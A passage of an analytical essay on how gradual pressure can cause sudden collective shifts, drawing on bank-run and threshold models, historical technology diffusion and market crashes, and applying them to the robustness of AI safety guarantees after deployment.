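*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives an example in which 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank's investments are worth $2 per dollar if it holds them to the end, but only $1 if it sells them early. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. Twenty-five people turn out to need their money early, so the bank sells $32 of investments to pay them. The other $68 doubles to $136, which gives each of the 75 who wait $1.81.

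Waiting pays less as more people withdraw early. If 50 people withdraw early, those who wait get $1.44 each, and if 60 do, they get $1.16. Waiting becomes worse than withdrawing once more than 56.25% of people withdraw. If everyone expects only 25 people to withdraw, the other 75 do best to wait, but if everyone expects a run, everyone does best to join it, even though the investments are sound.

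In Granovetter's terms, 25 depositors have a threshold of 0 and 75 have a threshold of 56.25%. The fixed points are 25% and 100%, and both are stable under small disturbances, so no run starts if depositors expect 27% to withdraw. For a run to start, something has to change most people's expectations at once. Diamond suggests that a newspaper story could do this even if many readers knew it was false, because they might expect others to act on it.

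The same mechanism can operate outside banks. Chicago Booth applies it to the 2007 collapse of the market for asset-backed commercial paper. Banks had set up vehicles that bought long-term mortgage securities with money borrowed for much shorter periods.

It is less clear how often real runs are purely self-fulfilling. An article from the Cato Institute argues that the theory owes more to myths than to American banking history. It cites an argument that in 1933 people ran on banks they considered sound because they expected Franklin Roosevelt to devalue the dollar and wanted to get gold before he did. On that account, the expected devaluation gave depositors a reason to withdraw regardless of what other depositors did.

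### Slightly different information

If two outcomes are possible, a safety analyst also needs to know which one will occur. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, argue that the ambiguity comes from assuming that everybody knows the same facts. In their model, speculators decide whether to bet against a currency whose value a government has fixed. If they all know the exact state of the economy, there is a middle range of states in which the currency falls if everyone attacks and holds if nobody does. If each speculator instead has a slightly different estimate, there is a single critical state, and the currency falls if and only if the economy is weaker than that.

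A simpler version appears in Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, which credits it to Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. Suppose firms are deciding whether to join a network in which AI agents make payments to one another. Joining is worth

$$\theta - 1 + l$$

where $\theta$ is the quality of the network and $l$ is the share of other firms that join. Staying out is worth 0. If every firm knows that $\theta$ is 0.4, then joining is worth 0.4 if all the others join and −0.6 if none do, so both outcomes are possible.

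Now suppose each firm sees only its own estimate of $\theta$, with a small random error. A firm whose estimate is below 0 stays out whatever the others do. A firm whose estimate is 0 expects about half the others to have lower estimates and stay out, so joining would lose it about 0.5. It stays out too, and so does a firm with a slightly higher estimate. Repeating this reasoning raises the cutoff below which firms stay out until it reaches 0.5. The same reasoning, starting with firms that would join whatever the others did, lowers the cutoff above which firms join to 0.5. Each firm therefore joins if its estimate is above 0.5 and stays out if it is below.

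This makes the location of the jump predictable, but the response can still be steep, and it is steeper when the firms' estimates are more precise. If the estimates have a standard error of 0.01, raising the network's quality from 0.48 to 0.52 raises the share of firms that join from 2% to 98%. With a standard error of 0.1, the same improvement raises the share only from 42% to 58%.

Public information can bring back the second outcome. Suppose all firms also read the same published review of the network. They learn about the network's quality and about what the other firms have read. Morris and Shin show that several outcomes become possible once public information is precise enough relative to private information. If private estimates have a standard error of 0.1, this happens when the standard error of the public estimate falls below about 0.17. So a review can have this effect even if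 it is less accurate than each firm's own estimate. The condition is again that the slope of a response curve exceeds 1.

Public news about an AI system, such as a widely reported accident, may therefore provoke a larger reaction than if people discovered the same facts separately. Public news can also calm people. Morris and Shin think that the American rescue package for the Mexican peso in the 1990s worked more because everyone could see it than because of its size.

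### Why removing the cause may not undo the effect

After a crowd's behavior changes suddenly, restoring the old conditions may not reverse the change. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Suppose thresholds have an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 points, so that about 4% of people riot. If the average falls to 24%, nearly everyone riots. Suppose the authorities then restore the average to 25%, and people go home only if the share of others rioting is below their threshold. Nobody goes home, because nearly everyone is still rioting. The average would have to rise above 75% before the riot collapsed.

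At an average of 25%, the crowd can therefore be at either 4% or 100%, depending on what happened before. A developer who tests an AI system may find a calm environment, and later find a very different one under the same measured conditions.

Each person in the riot would go home if enough others did. None of them has learned a lasting skill, unlike the fraudster who can still hijack accounts after the shop turns its detector off. Suppose shops started accepting AI agents because customers demanded it, and now continue because their competitors accept them. Withdrawing the model that started the change may leave them all using another one. To reverse the change, a government might have to get many shops to switch back together, or make the old arrangement far more attractive than it originally was.

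### Systems that undermine their own success

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to powerful AI in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They argue that developers train and test AI as if the rest of the world will stay the same. They imagine three AI systems that book restaurant tables in San Francisco and learn to make extra bookings to make sure their users get a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking. Tables end up empty in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people can't eat out, although each system does what its developer asked.

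They describe a system by its policy $\pi$, the rule by which it chooses actions. Let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and let $R(s,a)$ be the reward. Deployment causes "endogenous non-stationarity" if other people and systems respond in a way that makes

$$P_\pi(s'\mid s,a) \neq P(s'\mid s,a) \quad\text{or}\quad R_\pi(s,a) \neq R(s,a)$$

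where the subscript marks the world after they have responded. Unlike the basic distribution map, this definition allows for a sequence of decisions and for several actors with their own goals. But any change satisfies the definition, however small, so meeting it doesn't show that a safety guarantee will fail.

Their next claim resembles Goodhart's law: exploiting a regularity tends to destroy it. Suppose making a fraud detector one notch stricter would save an online shop €5,000 a month if fraudsters carried on as before. Each percentage point of fraud attempts that switches to account hijacking costs the shop €2,000. If 1% of attempts switch, the shop still gains €3,000. If 4% switch, it loses €3,000, even though a test on last year's data shows a gain of €5,000. Trivedi and colleagues call a system self-undermining when a change that improves its performance in training lowers its performance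 in use:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}} < 0$$

Here $J$ is performance and $\theta$ stands for the system's adjustable settings.

Appendix A of the paper proves that this happens if others respond in their own interest, their responses hurt the system, and those responses are strong enough. The proof adds the direct gain to the loss from other people's reactions, as in the shop's accounts. It is correct but limited, because it assumes the strength of the response. Somebody has to measure whether fraudsters switch 1% or 4% of their attempts.

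Some of the paper's evidence supports only the broader claim that people change in response to AI. For example, Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of GPS navigation formed weaker mental maps, and they count this as self-undermining. But people who navigate badly need GPS more, and nothing in the example makes GPS less accurate. The loss of skill doesn't fit the paper's definition of self-undermining, though it matters for safety because people may be unable to cope when the system fails.

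Trivedi and colleagues say that reactions to weak systems may be small, while reactions to more capable ones "arrive as sharper regime shifts". This is the most important claim for safety guarantees, but it is an assumption. They refer readers to the appendix for the formal discussion, but the appendix doesn't derive the claim. The proof has no variable for capability, and it assumes that other people's responses are differentiable, which rules out jumps. A later passage defines the harm from tipping into a worse equilibrium and cites Granovetter on how tipping can happen, but doesn't connect the chance of tipping to capability.

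More capable AI may still make sudden collective change more likely, because it gives people more reason to respond, and a bigger push is more likely to carry a crowd past a tipping point. But in Granovetter's model, the size of the jump depends on people's thresholds, not on how hard they are pushed. Capability would make jumps sharper if it also made people more alike or more dependent on one another, for example if millions of them let the same AI model decide when to move their money. Capability could also prevent a jump. A more capable fraud detector, for example, might stop account hijackings as well as card fraud, leaving fraudsters with nothing to switch to.

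A sufficiently capable system might also predict how people will respond and adjust for it. Trivedi and colleagues reply that deploying such a system creates unprecedented situations, that people respond to the prediction itself, and that there are too many actors to model. The 1954 results on public forecasts showed that the second point isn't decisive. The first and third are stronger, because a system can't calculate people's response without some way of learning what that response depends on.

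### What keeps responses gradual

Large differences between people can rule out jumps. For a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the steepest slope of $F$ is about $0.4/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 40 percentage points, the slope is below 1 everywhere, so gradual pressure produces a gradual response. But a small increase in variation can also cause a jump. In Granovetter's example, increasing the standard deviation from 10 to 12.3 points started the riot because it added enough people willing to go first.

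Most people also see only part of a crowd. Granovetter and a co-worker simulated crowds in which friends' behaviour counts for more than strangers'. The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 usually ended with one rioter instead of 100, because people responded to different parts of the crowd, which broke the chain. Such a chain may fail for many ordinary reasons.

Randomness in individual behavior can make a crowd's response more predictable while also making a riot more likely. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, repeated Granovetter's bell-curve example at the critical point, but let people sometimes join before their threshold or hold back after it. The average error rate was about 3%. Without errors, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the simulated crowds. With errors, every crowd of 100 reached full participation within about 25 steps,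 and every crowd of 1,000 within about 10. Errors also started riots in some groups that otherwise had too few instigators.

Costs and contracts can keep people from moving together. In Morris and Shin's currency model, a higher transaction cost reduces the range of conditions in which speculators attack. Morris and Shin warn that a small cost has the least effect where an attack would have the most drastic consequences. Diamond and Dybvig show that a bank can prevent runs by promising to suspend withdrawals once the expected number of people have taken their money. Those who can wait then have no reason to run before others do, because they know enough will be left for them. Government deposit insurance also removes that reason, and it works better when the number who need money early is uncertain.

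Slack also helps a system withstand disturbances. *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, a 2012 paper, warns that a tiny disturbance can push a system running at the edge of maximum efficiency, such as a supply chain with almost no spare stock, into a different regime.

Negative feedback can also dampen a response. Suppose every 10 people who join an activity put off 5 others. An initial push of 10 people then ends with a net increase of about 7. Many markets work this way because a good becomes more expensive as it becomes popular. But negative feedback can cause swings, as it did with the navigation app. Trivedi and colleagues cite simulations of electricity grids in which many automated devices respond to the same price signal, so they switch on together and then switch off together when the price rises.

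### Warning signs before a jump

Systems close to a tipping point sometimes recover more slowly from small disturbances. In the crowd model, a disturbance shrinks by the factor $s$, the slope of $F$, at each step. If $s$ is 0.5, half of it is gone after one step, but if $s$ is 0.95, that takes about 14 steps. Successive measurements then resemble one another more closely, and small shocks pile up. If shocks of the same size keep arriving, the variance of the outcome is proportional to

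$$\frac{1}{1-s^2}$$

which is nearly eight times as large at 0.95 as at 0.5.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues brought this idea to wide attention in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009), a review of work on ecosystems, climate and finance. In one of the best tests, *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and compared it with an undisturbed lake nearby. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. This is good evidence that the signals can work when pressure builds slowly and researchers measure often and have an undisturbed system for comparison.

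Researchers who study only systems that collapsed can overrate early warning signals. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that weren't approaching a tipping point and selected the runs that collapsed by chance. Common indicators gave too many false alarms in these runs. Variance can also rise just because the shocks have grown. If they double in size, the variance quadruples even though the slope hasn't changed.

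A real jump can also come without warning signals. Suppose the final value of the investments in Diamond's bank falls slowly from $2 per dollar invested to about $1.41. If nobody panics, exactly 25 people withdraw throughout the decline, and small disturbances die out at once because $F$ is flat there, so withdrawals give no warning. At that point, waiting becomes worse than leaving early even if nobody else runs, and all 75 remaining depositors leave. *SLO/GO Degradation-Loss Sensitivity in Climate-Human System Coupling* (2023) describes a related pattern in optimisation problems with several locally best solutions. The outcome hardly changes as conditions get worse, then changes dramatically when a different solution takes over.

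Short records make all of this harder. Suppose a company measures misuse of its AI system once a month for a year, and the true correlation between one month and the next is 0.5. The estimate would have a standard error of about 0.25, so the company could easily get 0.3 or 0.7 even if the underlying risk hadn't changed. Measuring daily would help if people responded to one another within days, but not if they took months. The company would learn more by asking people what would make them switch, just as the bank could ask its depositors how low returns would have to fall before they left.

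## What earlier technologies show

The models of riots and bank runs show that gradual pressure can cause a sudden change, but we need historical evidence to tell how often new technologies have had that effect. How suddenly a technology improved, how fast it spread, and how abruptly other people responded are separate questions. Most historical data cover improvement and spread, but a safety guarantee often depends on the response.

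### Factories and farms

Electric power is the standard example of slow spread. The economist Paul David used it in a 1990 essay, "The Dynamo and the Computer", to explain why computers had done little for productivity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a commentary on David's work, reports that two decades after the invention of the light bulb in 1879, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. By 1929, 45 years had passed since a factory first used an electric motor (Devine, 1983).

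Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, shafts and belts carried power from a central engine to the machines, and few owners wanted to scrap a plant that still worked. Many used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Electricity from power companies also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914.

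This slow spread ended in a sharp change in the economy. For about three decades, American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. The old trend implied a rise of at most about 10% over the decade, but the actual rise was 76%. David and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% relative to prices, which gave employers a new reason to reorganise their factories. It would have been hard to predict the timing of the surge from the number of electric motors alone.

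Tractors replaced horses about as slowly. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, while the number of tractors rose from about 250,000 to 4.7 million. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that tractor quality and wages explain the slow change, not farmers' failure to see the benefits sooner. Tractors kept improving throughout the period, and horses, which needed more labour, became a bad choice only when wages rose.

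Forecasts depend on why people adopt a technology slowly. If habit holds them back, a sudden improvement in the technology may change little for years. But if they are waiting for it to become worth its cost, as the fraudsters waited for account hijacking to become cheap, they will adopt it quickly when its cost falls quickly. In that case, the slow spread of tractors is weak evidence that a technology that gets cheaper much faster will also spread slowly.

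### The bomb and the satellite

Nuclear weapons were an abrupt advance in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of sudden technological advances, estimates that the gain equaled up to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no clear improvement in energy per dollar, though its evidence on cost is weak.

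People disagree about how sudden the atomic bomb was. In a forum discussion, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argues that people give the physics too much credit, since the bomb also required scaling up the production of uranium and plutonium. Another objects to choosing the measure and time window to make a discontinuity disappear. Both have a point, because the energy per kilogram jumped, but the factories that produced the material took years to build.

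Governments responded to the atomic bomb before it existed. The United States started its programme largely because it feared a German bomb, which Germany never built. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin gave a special committee sweeping powers to build a Soviet one. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, and five months later President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Governments made these decisions within weeks or months, but the weapons took years to build, so anyone measuring the Soviet response by counting bombs would have seen none for four years.

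The American reaction to Sputnik was large compared with the Soviet Union's technical lead. The Soviet Union launched the 84-kilogram satellite on 4 October 1957, and the first American satellite reached orbit less than four months later. Within a year of Sputnik's launch, the United States had created the Advanced Research Projects Agency and NASA, and had passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

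Americans had a serious reason for alarm, since Sputnik's rocket, the R-7, was also an intercontinental missile. AI Impacts calculates that the missile raised the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic from 288 knots to about 10,000, or about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the Soviet Union had announced a successful test of the missile that August, and the public reaction was much smaller. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik, and everyone knew that everyone else had heard of it. This fits Morris and Shin's argument that public information can provoke a larger reaction than the same facts would if people learned them separately.

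American institutions were also ready for change. NASA took over an existing aeronautics agency, and Congress had argued for years about federal aid to education. A visible event can trigger changes that many people already wanted, so governments may react strongly even to a small AI release.

### One city at a time

The automation of telephone switching is less famous, but economists have measured it better. In 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Mechanical switching let callers dial for themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated its arrival in American cities using AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages.

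Preparing a telephone exchange for dial service usually took two or three years. The company had to get regulators' approval, install the machinery, hand out dial telephones and print new directories. The changeover itself, called a cutover, took a few minutes. Cities of up to 100,000 people typically changed all at once, while larger ones changed in stages.

Nationally, however, the change to dial took decades. Dial telephones made up 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The process ended at midnight on 4 June 1978, when Santa Catalina Island in California got dial service, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, a second study by the same economists (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021). That was nearly 60 years after AT&T's first dial telephones and nearly 90 years after the invention of mechanical switching.

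AT&T took so long partly because the operators' work was tied to almost everything else the company did, including its equipment, prices and billing. Automation was also profitable only in larger markets. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers, so manual switching was especially costly in big cities. Feigenbaum and Gross found that a city's population explained far more about whether it had a cutover by 1940 than its income, workforce or unions did.

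The national curve can be smooth even though every city jumps. Let $T_c$ be the date on which city $c$ switches and $w_c$ its share of the country's telephones. Ignoring growth in the network, the national share on dial at time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \sum_c w_c\,\mathbf{1}\{T_c \le t\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{T_c \le t\}$ is 0 before the city switches and 1 afterwards. With 1,000 cities of equal size, each cutover raises $S$ by only a tenth of a percentage point. The sum stays smooth as long as the dates are spread out, and they were. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until March 1939.

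During the 1930s the national share of telephones on dial service rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points a year, but in a small city the share went from 0 to 100% in minutes. A safety guarantee usually covers a system in a particular place, such as one hospital or bank. Evidence that the country is changing slowly therefore doesn't establish that the guarantee's conditions will hold there.

### The operators and the women who came after them

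The telephone company chose when each cutover would happen, and local newspapers nearly always reported it, but it was still abrupt for many of the operators.

After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80%. Feigenbaum and Gross followed existing operators from one census to the next to find out what became of them. Many had changed their names when they married, so the economists traced them through family trees on a genealogy website. They compared each operator with similar working women from the same neighbourhood, and compared cities that had switched with cities that hadn't.

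Ten years later, operators in the cities that had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be working as operators, about a third below the rate elsewhere. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have a job at all. Among those still working, the switch raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. Turnover among operators ran as high as 40% a year, and the losses would probably have been larger if fewer of them had been planning to leave anyway.

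According to a 1933 government report, 18 of 78 displaced operators surveyed were back with the telephone company a year later, and 33 had found work in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

Young women who entered the job market later did better. The company mostly hired white, American-born women aged 16 to 25. Cutovers eliminated operator jobs for about 0.7% of this group, but the share with a job of any kind didn't measurably change. More of them worked as typists, secretaries and waitresses instead. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, so Feigenbaum and Gross think that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

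The estimated effect on employment was almost exactly zero, but its standard error was 0.43 points, so the data only weakly rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

An official who watched only the employment rate of young women would have concluded that nothing had happened, even as operators over 25 were losing their careers. Averages over people can hide local jumps, just as averages over cities can. The younger women could also find other work because the new machines did only one job. An AI system that could connect calls, type letters and take restaurant orders would have removed several of those alternatives at once.

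### Counting the jumps

AI Impacts tried to find out how common sudden advances are. It measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a trend stood at $y_0$ at time $t_0$, was rising by $r$ a year, and reached $y_1$ at time $t_1$, the discontinuity is

$$\frac{y_1-y_0}{r} - (t_1-t_0)$$

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year, and a new device takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, made in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if its researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

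Across 38 trends, the researchers found 88 discontinuities equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, which appeared in 12 of the 38 trends.

These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers searched for jumps. They collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, and Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that they offered between $50 and $500 for good examples. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counted big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and assumed that a closer look would confirm a third of them as large and robust, which would be 4 in 50, or 8%. Its author suspects that even this is too high.

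The count also depends on which curve a researcher extends. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in earlier ship sizes, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

A large number of years may also mean mainly that earlier progress was slow. For centuries, a message could cross the Atlantic only as fast as a ship, so the first telegraph cable in 1858 counts as a jump of 2,085 years, even though it failed within weeks. The measure captures how far a technology departed from earlier progress, not how much it changed people's lives.

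Jumps were rarer in measures closer to what people wanted from a technology. AI Impacts classified 16 of its trends as features of products, such as the size of ships, and 11 of these had a large discontinuity. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its job had one, although six is a small sample. Penicillin caused no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, also caused none that large in the contest's error rate, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years for comparison.

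The survey is therefore some evidence that most technologies improve without large jumps, and that large jumps do happen. It provides little evidence about how the world responds to these improvements. For example, its list of jumps in altitude doesn't include Sputnik, and it doesn't measure what Congress did after the launch.

### How long countries wait

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. They estimated each country's adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival there. Because historical records rarely include a technology's first use, they inferred its arrival date from the shape of the later growth in usage. The average lag was 45 years, but newer technologies arrived faster than older ones.

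*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that the gap between rich and poor countries in when new technologies arrived had narrowed, while the gap in how intensively they used them had widened. The number of countries or people that have started using a technology may therefore be a poor guide to its economic effect.

A sudden change can also follow a long lag. Mechanical switching took nearly 90 years to reach Santa Catalina, which then changed over at midnight. Adoption lags are good evidence of how long people will have before a technology reaches them, but weak evidence of how gradually it will change things when it does.

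### Will AI keep to the old pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI's effects will also arrive slowly. *Lab vs. Life*, which examines the assumptions of their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quotes its prediction that the large economic and social effects will take decades. In slides based on the essay and with the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products that use it, their early adoption, and the later adaptation of people and organisations. For example, a language model is a method, a code editor built on it is a product, and people who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. He stresses a "big gap between models and products".

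*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's later restatement of their view, concludes from this that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. It argues that society therefore has many chances to shape the outcome, even if AI systems start to improve themselves. If they are right, the world will often have time to notice and correct problems.

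Electrification is one of their main precedents, and medicine provides some of their best evidence. Their essay describes a sepsis-prediction tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software. When researchers tested it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and produced many false alarms. Today's models are far more capable, so this failure may not recur. But a hospital still has to check that a tool works on its own patients, and a more capable model doesn't shorten the wait to see which patients fall ill or recover.

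Early adoption of AI has nevertheless been quick. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, estimated that about one in six people worldwide used it in the second half of 2025, about three years after ChatGPT's release. Electric lighting reached only 3% of American homes after two decades, although wiring a house is a much bigger commitment than trying a chatbot.

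Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures include people who use AI only occasionally. Bick and colleagues estimated that AI assisted with between 1% and 5% of all work hours in 2024. This is a fair objection to measuring economic change by the number of users. But a 2024 estimate is old for a field that changes so quickly, and occasional use can still matter to safety. A fraudster who uses an AI tool once to learn how to hijack accounts adds almost nothing to the hours counted in a work survey.

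The main argument for faster change is that people need little new equipment to use AI. Factory owners had to replace buildings, and AT&T had to put a new telephone in every home. Most new AI users already own the phone or computer they need, although developers may have to build data centres. Technologies that fit into existing work have spread quickly before. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, vaccines and antibiotics, none of which required farmers or doctors to change much else. They also report a distinction between uses of AI that fit easily into an existing task, such as fraud detection, and uses that need a whole new system around them.

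AI can also do some of the adapting, such as writing the software that connects a model to a company's records, redrafting procedures and training staff. This shortens only the part of the delay spent on such work. Suppose a hospital needs 30 months to adopt a diagnostic system, 18 for software and procedures and 12 for a trial and regulators' approval. If AI does the first part in a tenth of the time, the total falls to about 14 months. However good the AI becomes, the total can't fall below 12 months unless somebody shortens the trial or the approval.

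So adoption will probably be much faster for some uses than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where a mistake could kill someone and an institution has to give permission, and weakest where one person can start using a system without asking anybody, as most criminals can.

Even if AI spreads slowly, the change in any one place may be large, because the technology keeps improving while an organisation prepares to adopt it. Suppose the length of tasks that models can complete continues to grow tenfold a year. If a hospital prepares for two years and then installs the latest model, that model will handle tasks a hundred times as long as the best model could when preparations began. The hospital could avoid taking this increase in one step by introducing weaker models along the way, but then it would have to test each of them.

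The telephone network's national curve stayed smooth because thousands of exchanges switched on different dates, each after its own preparation. AI may lack this protection, because a company can replace the model behind many customers' systems on the same night. If half of a country's online shops relied on one company's fraud detector, an update could change all their defences at once. The company could restore some of the protection by updating a few customers at a time and pausing long enough between updates to see how fraudsters react.

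## How markets have reacted

Abrupt responses to AI are most likely to appear in market prices, because investors can react to a new system before anybody has used it. A share's price depends on the profits people expect the company to earn over many years, so if investors learn today that a company's product will lose its customers in 2030, they sell the shares today. Fraudsters, by contrast, need days or weeks to notice a shop's new fraud detector and find a way around it.

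A standard formula shows how little news a large move needs. Let $D$ be next year's dividend, $r$ the yearly return investors want, and $g$ the rate at which they expect the dividend to grow forever. The share is then worth

$$P = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

Suppose a software company will pay a dividend of €1 per share next year, and investors require a return of $r$ = 8% and expect the dividend to grow by $g$ = 4% a year. The share is worth €1/($r$ − $g$), or €25. An AI company then announces a rival product, and investors cut their growth forecast to 3%. The share falls to €20, although every customer has stayed and next year's dividend is still €1. If investors had expected 6% growth, the same one-point cut would have taken the share from €50 to €33. The price responds continuously to the forecast, but the effect of a small change grows without limit as $g$ approaches $r$, so no single finite bound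 on sensitivity holds for every company.

Share prices also reflect what investors already expect. If investors foresee a slow decline in a company's sales, its share price can drop all at once on the day they first expect it. So a sudden change in a share price is weak evidence that anything else will change suddenly.

### Selling that leads to more selling

Prices can also drop suddenly without any news about profits if each sale prompts another. Two episodes from before today's AI show how this happens when many investors follow automatic rules.

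On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. Many pension funds were using a strategy called portfolio insurance, which sold share futures as prices fell so that the fund would never drop below a chosen value. This safety guarantee assumed that prices would move in small steps, with buyers at each one. A presidential commission chaired by Nicholas Brady estimated that the strategy covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. A typical programme sold more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall. The market fell by about 10% in the three days before the crash, which called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the funds had made less than $4 billion of them by Friday evening, so other traders could guess that more sales were coming and sell first.

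Suppose each $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.5%, and a fund with $1 billion of shares sells $20 million for each 1% fall. Its sales lower prices by another 0.01%. The fund can ignore that effect, and testing its rule on past prices will show no problem. If funds with a total of $75 billion follow the same rule, they sell $1.5 billion for each 1% fall, which lowers prices by another 0.75%. Further sales then turn an initial fall of 1% into a fall of 4%, or one without limit if the funds have $100 billion.

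Economists still dispute how much of the crash this explains, since markets also fell heavily in countries where few funds used the strategy. Hayne Leland, who had helped invent the strategy, and Gerard Gennotte argued in 1990 that hidden selling does far more damage than selling that traders know about in advance. If traders don't know that a fund is selling by rule, they may take its sales as a sign of bad news.

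The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was much quicker. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs it from records of every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

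The contract lost more than 5% in under 14 minutes. After a five-second halt the price began to rise, and within about 25 minutes it was back near its earlier level. American prosecutors later charged a London trader whose misleading orders had added to the selling pressure that day. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept trading as they did on calmer days while prices fell, so watching one of their programs for unusual behaviour would have given no warning.

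### A minor update in February 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026 Anthropic released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, an assistant that carries out office tasks using a customer's own files. A plugin tells the assistant how to do a particular kind of work and which tools and data to use. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* reports that the plugins covered fields such as law, sales and finance, and were available only to paying users, as a preview. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, reports that Anthropic had billed them as a fairly minor update.

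The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 16%, and shares in RELX, which owns the competing database LexisNexis, fell by 14%. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) reported that by Wednesday 4 February the S&P 500 software and services index had fallen for six sessions in a row and lost about $830 billion.

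The timing of the losses weakens the case that this was a clear failure of smoothness in the system, with an enormous response following a small release. The $830 billion is counted from 28 January, two days before the release. The index lost nearly 13% over the six sessions but just under 5% in the week after the plugins came out, so well over half of the loss came in the three sessions ending on Friday 30 January, the day of the release. Weak results from software companies had already hurt the sector, and judging by the same figures, the index was about 15% below its October peak before the six sessions began.

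The plugins do explain which companies fell most on the Tuesday. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) describes an expectations channel, in which news about what AI can do leads investors to revise their forecasts for some firms much more than for others. Investors may also have reacted less to the plugins themselves than to the implication that AI companies meant to compete with their own business customers. If so, in Leeper and Zha's terms, a small step convinced people that the regime had changed.

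Zahn (2026), in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, reports that most of the affected companies regained part of their losses on Wednesday but stayed below where they had started the week. On Thursday Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and shares of the financial-data company FactSet fell 10%. Analysts at the research firm Gartner thought investors were overreacting, because the plugins couldn't replace the software that runs a company's critical operations.

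### An essay with no news in it

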